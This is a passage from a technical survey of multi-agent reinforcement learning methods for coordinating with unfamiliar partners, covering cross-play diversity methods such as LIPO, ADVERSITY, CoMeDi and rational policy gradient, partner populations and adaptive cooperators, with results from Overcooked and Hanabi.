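With a small penalty, the program finds (A, C), the other good equilibrium. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, it selects (A, D) instead. But D gives a lower score than C whatever the row player does. Choosing D is self-sabotage, since the column player harms the shared task only because the training objective rewards a low score with a partner from the first pair.

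### LIPO

Charakorn and colleagues call their method LIPO, short for "learning incompatible policies". It trains a population all at once. They found more of the possible solutions with LIPO than with the methods they compared it to, both in a one-move matrix game and in a game where two agents must meet at a landmark. In one version of the meeting game, four pairs covered all the landmarks.

They also tested a version of Overcooked with several recipes. In one run with eight pairs, two pairs preferred tomato and carrot salad, two preferred chopped lettuce, and the other four each preferred a different recipe. Pairs with the same favourite may differ in some other way, or they may just refuse to work together.

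The penalty also discourages LIPO from learning two strategies that are different but fully compatible. Charakorn and colleagues therefore give each policy a random input and reward it for behaving in recognisably different ways as the input changes. This produces variations within each convention, such as different routes to the same landmark.

LIPO does not prevent self-sabotage. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives agents an incentive to work against anyone who behaves differently, and that such agents might refuse to adapt to a person.

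### ADVERSITY in Hanabi

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They started with four existing agents: the Rank Bot, Color Bot and Clone Bot described earlier, and an agent trained with off-belief learning. They used a simplified version of LIPO to train new agents against each one. A new agent played most of its training games with itself and the rest with the existing agent. In the games with the existing agent, the rewards were reversed.

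The new agents scored almost 24 when paired with themselves and practically zero with the agent they had trained against. They got the low scores through sabotage, playing one to two cards per game that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. They did much the same with agents they had not encountered in training. On average, they were responsible for losing 2.67 of the team's three lives.

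ADVERSITY, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, prevents the agent from knowing whether it is in self-play or cross-play. It builds on off-belief learning, which reinterprets past actions as if some other policy had chosen them. At each step, the training program randomly picks one of two interpretations of the game so far:

- With probability $1-\lambda$, it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent made all the past moves. The new agent's partner is a copy of itself, and the rewards count as usual.
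- With probability $\lambda$, it assumes that the existing agent made all the past moves. That agent also makes the partner's next move, and the rewards for this step and the next count negatively.

The new agent sees the same history in self-play and cross-play, so it can't sabotage only the cross-play steps. It has to find actions that work under its own convention and fail under the existing agent's. Cui and colleagues train a series of seven agents, each using the one before it to interpret past moves, and reduce $\lambda$ from 0.25 to zero over the series. The last agents train without any penalty and still keep the new convention, much as a pair of agents in a stag hunt can keep hunting the stag after the original payoffs are restored.

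The table compares the two methods. "Between runs" is the cross-play score of new agents from separate runs against the same existing agent.

| Existing agent | Simplified LIPO: with existing agent | Between runs | Sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: with existing agent | Between runs | Sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
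| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

The sabotage counts show why cross-play scores alone are a misleading way to compare the two methods. Simplified LIPO looks better on cross-play because it scores lower with the existing agents, but ADVERSITY's sabotage counts are close to the 0.06 that the off-belief agent records in self-play through mistakes and risky bets.

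The best evidence that ADVERSITY finds real conventions comes from the agents trained against Rank Bot. They learned to mark playable cards with colour hints instead of rank hints. One of them scored about 20 with Color Bot, although the two had never trained together. The corresponding agent from simplified LIPO scored about 1.

The results are less consistent for the other existing agents. Agents trained in separate runs against the off-belief agent scored only 8.33 when paired with each other, so they probably learned several different conventions. ADVERSITY also takes a lot of computation, and it only works in turn-based games with hidden information where everyone sees each action. It can reinterpret a history in Hanabi by assuming different hidden cards, but in Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing to reinterpret.

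### CoMeDi and mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi to work without hidden information. It trains one pair at a time and leaves earlier pairs unchanged. LIPO instead trains all its pairs together, which can make learning unstable, as *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) points out.

Sarkar and colleagues want a set of conventions in which any future partner can find a good match. They show that adding a convention $\pi_n$ improves the average match by at least

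$$p(\pi_n)\,\bigl[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{\pi^*}J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\bigr],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the chance that a partner uses the new convention and $\pi^*$ ranges over the earlier ones. The bracket is the cross-play objective with $\lambda=1$. Sabotage makes the bracket larger, but hardly any real partner plays that way, so $p(\pi_n)$ is close to zero and the convention is useless. The usual training objective leaves out $p(\pi_n)$ because the designer doesn't know it.

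A saboteur first has to identify its partner, which it can do with what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. In their Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same pair picks it up, while any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook stops cooperating. The handshake reduces the pair's self-play reward very little.

CoMeDi counters this with mixed-play. For a random number of steps at the start of an episode, the program mixes actions from self-play and cross-play. The rest of the episode is ordinary self-play, and the agents learn only from this second part. They therefore encounter abandoned plates in games where cooperation still pays. The full objective adds the mixed-play score $J_M$ with weight $\beta$:

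$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

Blind Bandits shows what the penalty does when sabotage isn't a problem. Two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's. Many compatible combinations of policies reach one reward, S, but only one convention reaches a second reward, G. A method that rewards differences in actions usually finds several versions of S. CoMeDi first learned S, then consistently learned G across ten training runs, because another version of S would have lost as much in cross-play as it gained in self-play.

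Balance Beam tests the defence against sabotage. Two players stand on a line of five positions and must both move at every step. They earn a high reward for landing on the same position, but stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table shows the second convention that CoMeDi found with different mixed-play weights.

| Weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
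|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the agents stepped off the line on purpose. With too much of it, they partly copied the first convention. A weight of 0.5 gave a perfect self-play score and no obvious sabotage. To choose the weight this way in a new game, however, a designer would need to know what sabotage looks like in that game.

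Sarkar and colleagues also trained eight conventions for Overcooked's Coordination Ring and checked which ones matched situations that arose in games with people. The first convention, from ordinary self-play, was the best match in half of the clear cases, and the third and eighth together accounted for another 40%. Three of the eight were never the best match, which suggests that the search also found conventions people don't use.

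Mixed-play can't fully solve the problem, because sabotage doesn't always depend on recognising the partner. The matrix game above has only one move and nothing to observe. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that neither ADVERSITY nor CoMeDi can prevent the choice of D. This is slightly too strong for CoMeDi, since mixed-play in a one-move game amounts to extra weight on self-play. At $\alpha=0.5$, a $\beta$ above 1.5 would make (A, C) the best choice again (own calculation), but reducing the cross-play penalty would have the same effect.

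### Rational policy gradient

Lauffer and colleagues rule out sabotage by restricting which policies an agent may learn. They call a policy rational if it is a best response to at least one possible partner. If $O_i$ is the original objective, such as a low score with another agent, agent *i* now solves

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m) \quad \text{such that } \pi_i \text{ is a best response to some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

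In their first example, a victim tries to maximize the shared reward and an adversary tries to minimize it. The payoffs below fit their description of the outcomes.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always plays E, which gives the victim −1 whatever it does, so the victim learns nothing. A rational adversary can't play E because E is never a best response. If the victim plays A, the rational adversary plays D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim can respond by playing B more often.

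If the victim plays A with probability *q*, it earns *q* against C and $1-q$ against D. The adversary picks whichever gives the lower payoff, so the victim does best with $q=0.5$, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. However, this strategy gives up the payoff of 1 that the victim could earn by always playing A with a partner who has learned to match it.

#### Training through a manipulator

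The program can't check every possible partner to see whether a policy is rational. Rational policy gradient instead pairs each agent that has an adversarial objective with its own training partner, called a manipulator. The agent, called the base agent, learns to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator tries to steer that learning so that the base agents meet the adversarial objective when they play each other. After training, the designer discards the manipulators.

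Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of base agent *i* and $\theta_i^M$ those of its manipulator. Each update has three steps:

1. The program copies each base agent and trains the copy for one or more steps with the manipulator: $\theta_i'=\theta_i+\eta_1\nabla_{\theta_i}U(\theta_i,\theta_i^M)$.
2. The copies play each other. The program works out how a small change in each manipulator would have changed what its copy learned, and so the original objective, then adjusts the manipulator: $\theta_i^M\leftarrow\theta_i^M+\eta_2\nabla_{\theta_i^M}O_i(\theta_1',\ldots,\theta_m')$.
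3. The real base agent takes one step towards a best response to the adjusted manipulator.

The second step resembles the peer-learning correction in Meta-MAPG. In the victim example, looking several steps ahead also stopped the agents from cycling and let the victim settle on the even mix of A and B.

Base agents may behave badly with each other because they have only trained with their manipulators. Lauffer and colleagues therefore include a small amount of training between base agents, with a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi. They found that lower weights are better for finding different conventions and higher weights are better for making agents robust, but the manipulators lose their influence if the weight is too high.

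#### Results

Lauffer and colleagues applied the plain cross-play objective, CoMeDi and the rational version of the objective to Overcooked's Cramped Room.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Plain cross-play objective | 240 | 1.25 |
| Objective with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods' agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that a stranger couldn't serve any soup, which suggests that their low scores reflect sabotage rather than incompatible conventions. Ordinary self-play agents in Gessler and colleagues' experiments scored almost as well with each other as with themselves in this kitchen, which also suggests sabotage.

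The rational agents didn't sabotage, but they also didn't find two incompatible conventions. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. They fixed an agent that scored 240 in self-play and trained a rational adversary against it. The pair scored only 4.6, because the fixed agent expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise and the adversary went anticlockwise. So there are two workable ways to move, at least for inflexible cooks. The agents that scored 240 in cross-play may have learned to handle both, perhaps helped by their training with each other.

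In Forced Coordination, agents trained with rational policy gradient played nearly perfectly with any partner when their job was to collect the onions their partner passed to them. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they still cooperated much better with partners from other training runs than self-play agents did.

A coin-collecting game called STORM gives clearer evidence that the method can find different conventions. Agents collect red and green coins, and earn 1 if they produce the same colour when they interact. The manipulators led one base agent to collect red and the other green. In cross-play, the two noticed the mismatch and collected a matching coin, so they still earned a partial reward. CoMeDi's agents earned nothing in cross-play. When the researchers added a square that reduces both players' reward by 0.1 per time step, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it to lower their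 score, while the rational agents avoided it.

The search for weaknesses can fail. In a version of STORM where agents can't see their partner's position, one rational adversary lowered a self-play agent's score only from 0.98 to 0.96. A second kind of adversary, trained to find partners with whom the agent does much worse than another agent could, lowered the score to 0.16.

The Hanabi tests used smaller decks, with either three colours and three ranks or four of each, so perfect scores are 9 and 16. Lauffer and colleagues chart the cross-play scores from five runs per method but don't state the averages. Self-play agents from different runs cooperated much better when the entropy coefficient, which encourages random choices, was 0.05 instead of 0.01. This is surprising given how badly such agents do together in full Hanabi. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the smaller decks or the agents'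 lack of memory left less room for specialized conventions. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether rational policy gradient can find the conventions of the full game.

Training took about six times as long as ordinary self-play, and the gradient estimates are noisy enough to require large batches. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the process converges to rational policies.

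Their definition of rationality also has a gap in longer games (own argument). A best response only needs to do well in situations that arise with its partner. For example, a cook might sabotage the kitchen whenever its partner ignores the misplaced plate. If the partner always picks up the plate, and would stop cooperating without this handshake, the handshake is worthwhile and the sabotage never happens. The cook's policy can then be a best response, so the definition allows it. Rational policy gradient may still avoid such policies in practice, because it never directly rewards a base agent for failing and because base agents do some of their training with each other.

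### What each search can miss

Cross-play methods penalize agents for playing well with earlier agents. In a single-move game, if the earlier agent is fixed, this penalty amounts to a change in the payoffs, so these methods are a special case of reward randomization, which also changes the payoffs.

The stag hunt shows how useful that change can be (own calculation). Suppose the first pair has learned to take the hare. In the second pair, subtract from each player's payoff $\lambda$ times what the same action would earn beside a hare hunter. Player 1's gradient becomes

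$$K\theta_2-(1-\lambda)(d-c),$$

so the threshold for hunting falls from $\theta^*$ to $(1-\lambda)\theta^*$. At $\lambda=0.5$, it is below one half however dangerous it is to hunt alone. With the example payoffs, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium from a random start rises from 1.4% to 58%. The designer needs no random payoffs and no list of reward features, only a pair that has already settled on the hare.

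In longer games, the designer's choice of features limits which equilibria reward randomization can find. Sarkar and colleagues consider that choice impractical in complex environments. If no combination of weights favours a particular equilibrium, training will find it only by chance. For example, if the features treat all colours alike, no weighting can favour one version of a Hanabi colour code over a relabelled version.

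Cross-play methods can tell relabelled codes apart, but this can waste effort. LIPO could fill its population with the 120 versions of one colour code without finding a new way to play. ADVERSITY is less prone to this because off-belief learning discourages arbitrary codes.

Cross-play methods can also miss equilibria that earn less than the ones already found. Suppose the earlier pair scores *m*, and a new convention scores *s* in self-play and *x* with the earlier pair. The objective prefers the new convention to a copy of the old one only if

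$$m-s<\lambda(m-x).$$

If an existing Hanabi pair scores 24 and strangers score 0, a weight of 0.25 allows only new conventions that score more than 18. A higher weight would allow weaker conventions but also make sabotage more rewarding.

Sometimes no cross-play weight $\alpha$ is enough to make LIPO cover every convention. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which agents must meet in one of four corners, and some corners pay more than others. Four policies that cover all the corners score $36-48\alpha$ on LIPO's objective. Four policies that cover only two corners, with two policies for each, score $40-40\alpha$. The second set scores higher for every positive $\alpha$, so the objective favors duplicates over the two missing conventions. The same problem affects BRDiv, a related method from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust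 Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023).

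## What a diverse set of training partners does for play with strangers

A set of conventions is not yet an agent that can play with strangers. Most methods get from one to the other in two stages, as Tang and colleagues did with their adaptive agent. The designer first builds a partner population, then freezes it and trains a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from it. If the population consists of the policies $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K$, the cooperator's policy $\pi_C$ should maximize the average score

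$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi_C,\pi_k).$$

The cooperator has to infer from its partner's behaviour which one it has.

Suppose the walkers from the corridor example meet ten times in a row, and one of them always keeps to the same side. An agent that learned in self-play to keep left scores 10 with a partner that keeps left and 0 with one that keeps right. An agent that trained with both kinds of partner can choose a side at random at the first meeting and copy its partner from then on, which gives it an average score of 9.5 with either kind.

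This works only under three conditions. The training population has to include the stranger's way of playing. If every training partner kept left, the cooperator would never learn to copy. The cooperator also needs a memory and more than one meeting so that it can adapt. Finally, the training partners have to be realistic. They never changed sides, but a person might. If the stranger also copies whatever the other walker did last, a collision at the first meeting makes both switch, and they collide in all ten meetings.

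### Partners with different levels of skill

To get varied partners for fictitious co-play, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents with different seeds and kept three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints serve as less skilled partners without extra training.

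The checkpoints mattered most. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game in five kitchens. The test partners were a network that imitates human play, self-play agents from new seeds, and untrained networks.

| Test partner | Full method | Without checkpoints | Without checkpoints, but with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
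| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the cooperator delivered less than half as many soups with the agent that imitates a human, even though it still trained with 32 finished agents and whatever conventions they had learned. Coping with a clumsy partner therefore seems to matter more in Overcooked than knowing many conventions. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that agents often fail because they reach unfamiliar situations, since a clumsy partner leaves the kitchen in states that two experts would never produce.

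Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played with every type of agent and, after every two games, said which partner they preferred. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, agents that learned together in a population, and agents trained with an imitation of human play. The players also strongly preferred them. This mattered in 2021 because the leading method until then, from Carroll and colleagues, needed recordings of human games.

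### Rewarding a population for variety

Different seeds may still lead to the same convention, so other methods give the population a bonus for variety. They measure it with entropy, written $H$, which is 0 for a choice that is certain and $\ln n$ for a random choice between $n$ equally likely options. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the population's policies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}=H(\bar\pi)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(\pi_k),$$

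is zero if all the partners choose alike, and high if each makes a predictable choice that differs from the others'. Trajectory diversity, which Lupu and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends this measure from single decisions to whole games.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, start from a different measure, which adds the average entropy of the policies to the average difference between every pair. It takes long to compute for a large population, and because the differences have no upper limit, it could make training unstable. They replace it with a lower bound, the population entropy $H(\bar\pi)$. In practice, an agent that takes action *a* in situation *s* receives

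$$R(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s),$$

so an action earns a larger bonus if the population as a whole rarely takes it.

Population entropy equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' policies plus their average entropy, so it rewards randomness within each agent as much as differences between agents. Two agents at a fork in the road illustrate this (own calculation).

| What the two agents do | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Population entropy |
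|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 0.69 |

The coin-tossers get the full bonus even though they are identical. Something similar probably happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which tried eight values of the weight $\alpha$ in each of five kitchens. Small weights had little consistent effect. At the two largest weights, the population entropy in Counter Circuit was 1.791, just below the maximum of $\ln 6\approx1.792$ for Overcooked's six actions, so the population's average policy was almost uniformly random.

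Measuring whole games has a different weakness. Suppose two cooks follow the same fixed routine, except that one always waits a moment before starting. They never produce exactly the same game, so the plain Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum (own argument).

Zhao and colleagues also train the cooperator more often with the partners it scores worst with, because an agent that trains equally often with everyone may concentrate on the partners with whom it is easy to score. They rank the partners by the cooperator's current score with each, from 1 for the best to $K$ for the worst, and draw each partner with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power $\beta$. With four partners and $\beta=1$, the hardest partner appears in 40% of games and the easiest in 10%.

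### How similar a training partner has to be

Zhao and colleagues support the idea of coverage with a proof that if the population includes a policy close enough to a person's, the cooperator's score with that training partner sets a lower limit on its score with the person.

A simple version of the argument shows how close the two must be (own calculation). Suppose the training partner and the person can differ in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of their choices in any situation. Over *T* time steps, their games stay identical with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$, so the cooperator's average scores with them differ by at most

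$$\bigl[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\bigr]\,S_{\max},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In an Overcooked game of 400 steps, a 1% difference already allows a gap of 98% of the maximum score. To keep the gap below 10%, the two would have to agree on all but about one action in 3,800. No realistic population will contain such a near-copy of a human player.

In practice, a much looser similarity may be enough. Two people who both fetch onions and leave the serving to their partner need the same help, even if they walk around the counter in different directions. But the proof doesn't apply to this looser similarity, so whether a population covers strangers well enough has to be tested by experiment.

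### Partners written as computer programs

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) varies these broader strategies directly. A language model reads a description of a game and proposes many ways a player might behave, such as a cook who specialises in getting onions into the pot. It selects the best proposals, writes each one as a short Python program, and checks from the program's play whether it behaves as described. If it does not, a second model suggests corrections and the first model tries again.

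Teiletche and colleagues tested cooperators in four games:

- Rendezvous: two agents score 2 if they meet at the same one of four landmarks.
- Foraging: agents collect food, some of which is too heavy for one agent.
- Predator-prey: an agent can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, while a stag takes two agents and earns 2.
- Overcooked: two cooks share a large room.

In each game, they paired the cooperators with four scripted partners written without a language model. Each cell shows the average reward, followed by the worst case, which is the reward with the lowest-scoring partner in each of five runs, averaged over the runs. CoMeDi is the method from the previous section that searches for incompatible conventions.

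| Source of training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 1.21 / 1.04 | 63 / 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 41 / 0.0 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 1.45 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 34 / 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 86 / 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.70 / 1.41 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.59 / 1.33 | 121 / 31.2 |

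PopGen scores highest in every comparison, but the evidence is strongest in predator-prey, which is much like a stag hunt. The worst-case result in Overcooked is far less certain because its standard deviation, 44.6, is larger than its mean, 31.2. Since the reward can't be negative, at least one of the five runs must have scored about 11 or less, no better than CoMeDi's average (own calculation).

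PopGen's higher average in Overcooked comes from a single test partner, a cook that fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen's cooperator scored 341 with this partner, while CoMeDi's scored 81. CoMeDi's cooperator scored 141 and 112 with the two partners that only serve, while PopGen's scored 53 with each. Without the partner that never serves, CoMeDi would average 88 and PopGen 47 (own calculation).

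PopGen's cooperator adapts to its partner. When the partner filled and started the pots, the cooperator served about eight soups per game and hardly touched the onions. With a partner that only served, it put about five onions in the pot and served nothing. The cooperators from self-play and fictitious co-play never put an onion in the pot with any of the four partners.

#### Weak comparison populations

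Teiletche and colleagues attribute the poor results of self-play populations to a collapse into a few conventions, but a population of four is too small to cover every convention reliably. In rendezvous, four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and four agents that each chose a landmark at random would cover 2.7 (own calculation). With the 32 seeds that Strouse and colleagues used, random choices would miss a landmark only about once in 2,500 populations.

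The self-play agents had barely learned the game in this Overcooked kitchen. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of 20 agents with itself, serving soup rounded to 0% of the subtasks for every agent. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents delivered soup regularly in other kitchens. PopGen's advantage over the self-play populations in this kitchen therefore reflects the training partners' competence as well as their variety.

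#### How many partners are enough

Teiletche and colleagues trained Overcooked cooperators with one, two, three, four, six or eight different PopGen partners, adding copies to bring each population to eight so that only the variety changed. With one or two different training partners, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case reward was much higher, averaging up to 39. Adding a fourth raised the average reward by 34%, and further ones added little.

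The plateau probably comes from Overcooked itself, which has only a few subtasks to divide. Each test partner does only some of them. Hanabi would need many more training partners, since a single colour code has 120 equally good versions.

#### Code or rewards

Teiletche and colleagues also compared two ways of turning a description into a partner. The language model either wrote the partner's program or wrote a reward function that the researchers used to train a neural network. The programs behaved as described in 66% of test games, and the trained networks did so in 43%. The difference was largest in foraging, where the rates were 61% and 13%. Cooperators that trained with the programs also earned more in all four games than those that trained with the networks. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, while training a network took 48 minutes.

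The exact percentages depend on the judgement of Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that wrote the programs. Still, the result matters for any method that creates variety by changing rewards, including reward randomization, because an agent trained on a new reward may not learn the behaviour the designer intended.

### Larger populations

Training a separate network for every partner takes a lot of memory and time. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, introduce ScaPT, in which all partners share most of one network and each has only a small output section of its own. Partners that share so much tend to behave alike. ScaPT counters this by trying to raise the mutual information

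$$I(A;U\mid H),$$

which measures how much an action *A* reveals about which partner *U* took it, given what that partner has observed, *H*. When one partner chooses an action, training lowers the value that the other partners assign to it.

Without this term, the partners soon chose the same action in practically every situation. Making the term ten times as strong as usual did not increase the variety and made the partners play worse.

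Hui and colleagues first tried ScaPT in one-move games where each player chooses from up to 100 options. With two training partners and 50 options, agents from different runs coordinated badly under every method. With larger populations, ScaPT did considerably better, but the other methods still did badly.

The next table shows average scores in five-player Hanabi with partners trained by other self-play methods. In this comparison, trajectory diversity and the maximum-entropy method also use ScaPT's shared network.

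| Population size | Trajectory diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Going from two partners to five helps every method, but going from eight to fifteen seems to hurt. Hui and colleagues suggest that each algorithm has its own best population size. The partners in a large population may also get too little practice, because all the models trained for the same number of rounds. With four seeds and standard errors of up to 1.8 points, the drop could be partly chance.

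In another comparison, Hui and colleagues limited every method to the memory of one small server. ScaPT scored 11.39, while the original versions of maximum entropy and trajectory diversity scored 6.69 and 4.22. Those two could fit only one partner each in memory, so the comparison shows the benefit of saving memory, not which method creates a better variety of partners.

### Recognising a partner during the game

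A cooperator trained with diverse partners may still not adapt to each one. Because it maximizes its average reward across partners, it may learn one compromise that works tolerably with everybody. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, argue that this happens often. They split the cooperator into an upper level, which picks a skill based on the partner's recent behaviour, and a lower level, which carries it out. An extra reward makes the skills produce different actions from one another. They report that this method beat the ones they compared it with in Overcooked, both with simulated partners and with people.

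A more explicit approach keeps a running estimate of the partner's type. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the researchers train a network on recorded games to predict what a player will do next. They group the players' styles into *K* types and train a cooperator to respond to each type. During a game with a stranger, the agent gives each type *c* a weight $w_c$ and updates it after every action:

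$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c'=(1-\mu)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\mu}{K}.$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the probability that a player of type *c* would have taken the action *a* that the partner just took, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the agent learns. The second step gives every type a small equal share, set by $\mu$, so no type's weight falls to zero.

That small share lets the agent update its belief quickly when the partner changes. Suppose there are four types, and each action multiplies the odds in favour of the partner's true type by 1.65. If the partner switches type after 100 steps, an agent without the equal share needs another 100 steps to detect the switch, while an agent with $\mu=0.01$ needs about 10 (own calculation). Li and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version without the equal share kept responding as if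 it were playing with the old partner, and its reward dropped in the second half.

The TALENTS agent was compared with a plain best response to the population and with GAMMA, which trains a cooperator with artificial partners drawn from a learned model of partner behaviour. The test partners were 12 agents trained with reward bonuses for particular jobs, such as washing dishes.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
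|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

In Forced Coordination, the plain best response did best. Li and colleagues suspect that each cook's job in this kitchen is so fixed that preparing for many kinds of partner only hurts performance. They also recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with each agent. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives, and the players rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response.

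An agent can't recognise its partner when the partner is out of view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) limits each agent's view to its surroundings and trains the cooperator to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will do next. The cooperator scored 249 in an open kitchen with partners it had not met in training, compared with 163 for GAMMA and 142 for fictitious co-play. In Forced Coordination, all seven methods scored between 18 and 25, with standard errors of 4 to 9, so none was clearly better. Again, modelling the partner helped most where the cooks had a choice of roles.

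### Varying the kitchen

Jha and colleagues (2025) tried changing the environment instead of the partner. In cross-environment cooperation, a single self-play agent trains in a large number of randomly generated kitchens. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\bigl[J_m(\pi,\pi)\bigr],$$

where *m* is a random kitchen and $J_m$ the score there. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that such an agent also plays better with people, although it has only ever played with itself.

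A likely reason is that many arbitrary habits don't carry over between kitchens. A convention like "always use the left pot" can be useless in the next kitchen, so the agent has to respond to what it sees. It also encounters a far wider range of situations, which helped Gessler and colleagues' agents too.

Jha and colleagues also tried varying partners and kitchens together, but did not get good results. Zhang and colleagues make the combination work. They train self-play agents across many kitchens and keep early, middle and late checkpoints, as in fictitious co-play. They then train a cooperator across many kitchens with these checkpoints as partners. The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do.

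In a simple foraging game, two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new places, even with familiar partners. Cross-environment cooperation handled new places well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as the combined method. So training in varied surroundings alone didn't stop the agents from forming conventions in this game.

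In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined method with agents trained specifically for each of the five original kitchens. The combined method's agent had the best average score both in cross-play and with an imitation of human play, even though it had never seen those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, the specialised agents failed and the combined method again beat cross-environment cooperation.

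Each of 73 people was then assigned to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents. The combined method scored significantly higher than all the others, and players rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from varied partners. The combined method differs from cross-environment cooperation in two ways, the partner population and the prediction task, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

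Zhang and colleagues also used a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently the partners in each population act in the same situation. Their own partners varied the least by this measure.

| Partner population | Average difference across the population | Smallest difference between two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
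| Maximum entropy | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

The least varied population produced the best cooperator, so high divergence among training partners is not enough to produce one. A bonus for variety across a whole population also allows near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, two of the maximum-entropy partners were nearly identical.

The cooperator mainly learned how skilled its partners were. Zhang and colleagues could tell from its internal state whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and more accurately as the game went on. The cooperator also used this information, for example when one pot had two onions and a nearer pot had one. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearer pot and left its partner to add the last one, but with an unskilled partner, it finished the pot that needed only one more. This fits Strouse and colleagues'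 finding that checkpoints were the most useful part of their population.

### What the usual tests can and can't show

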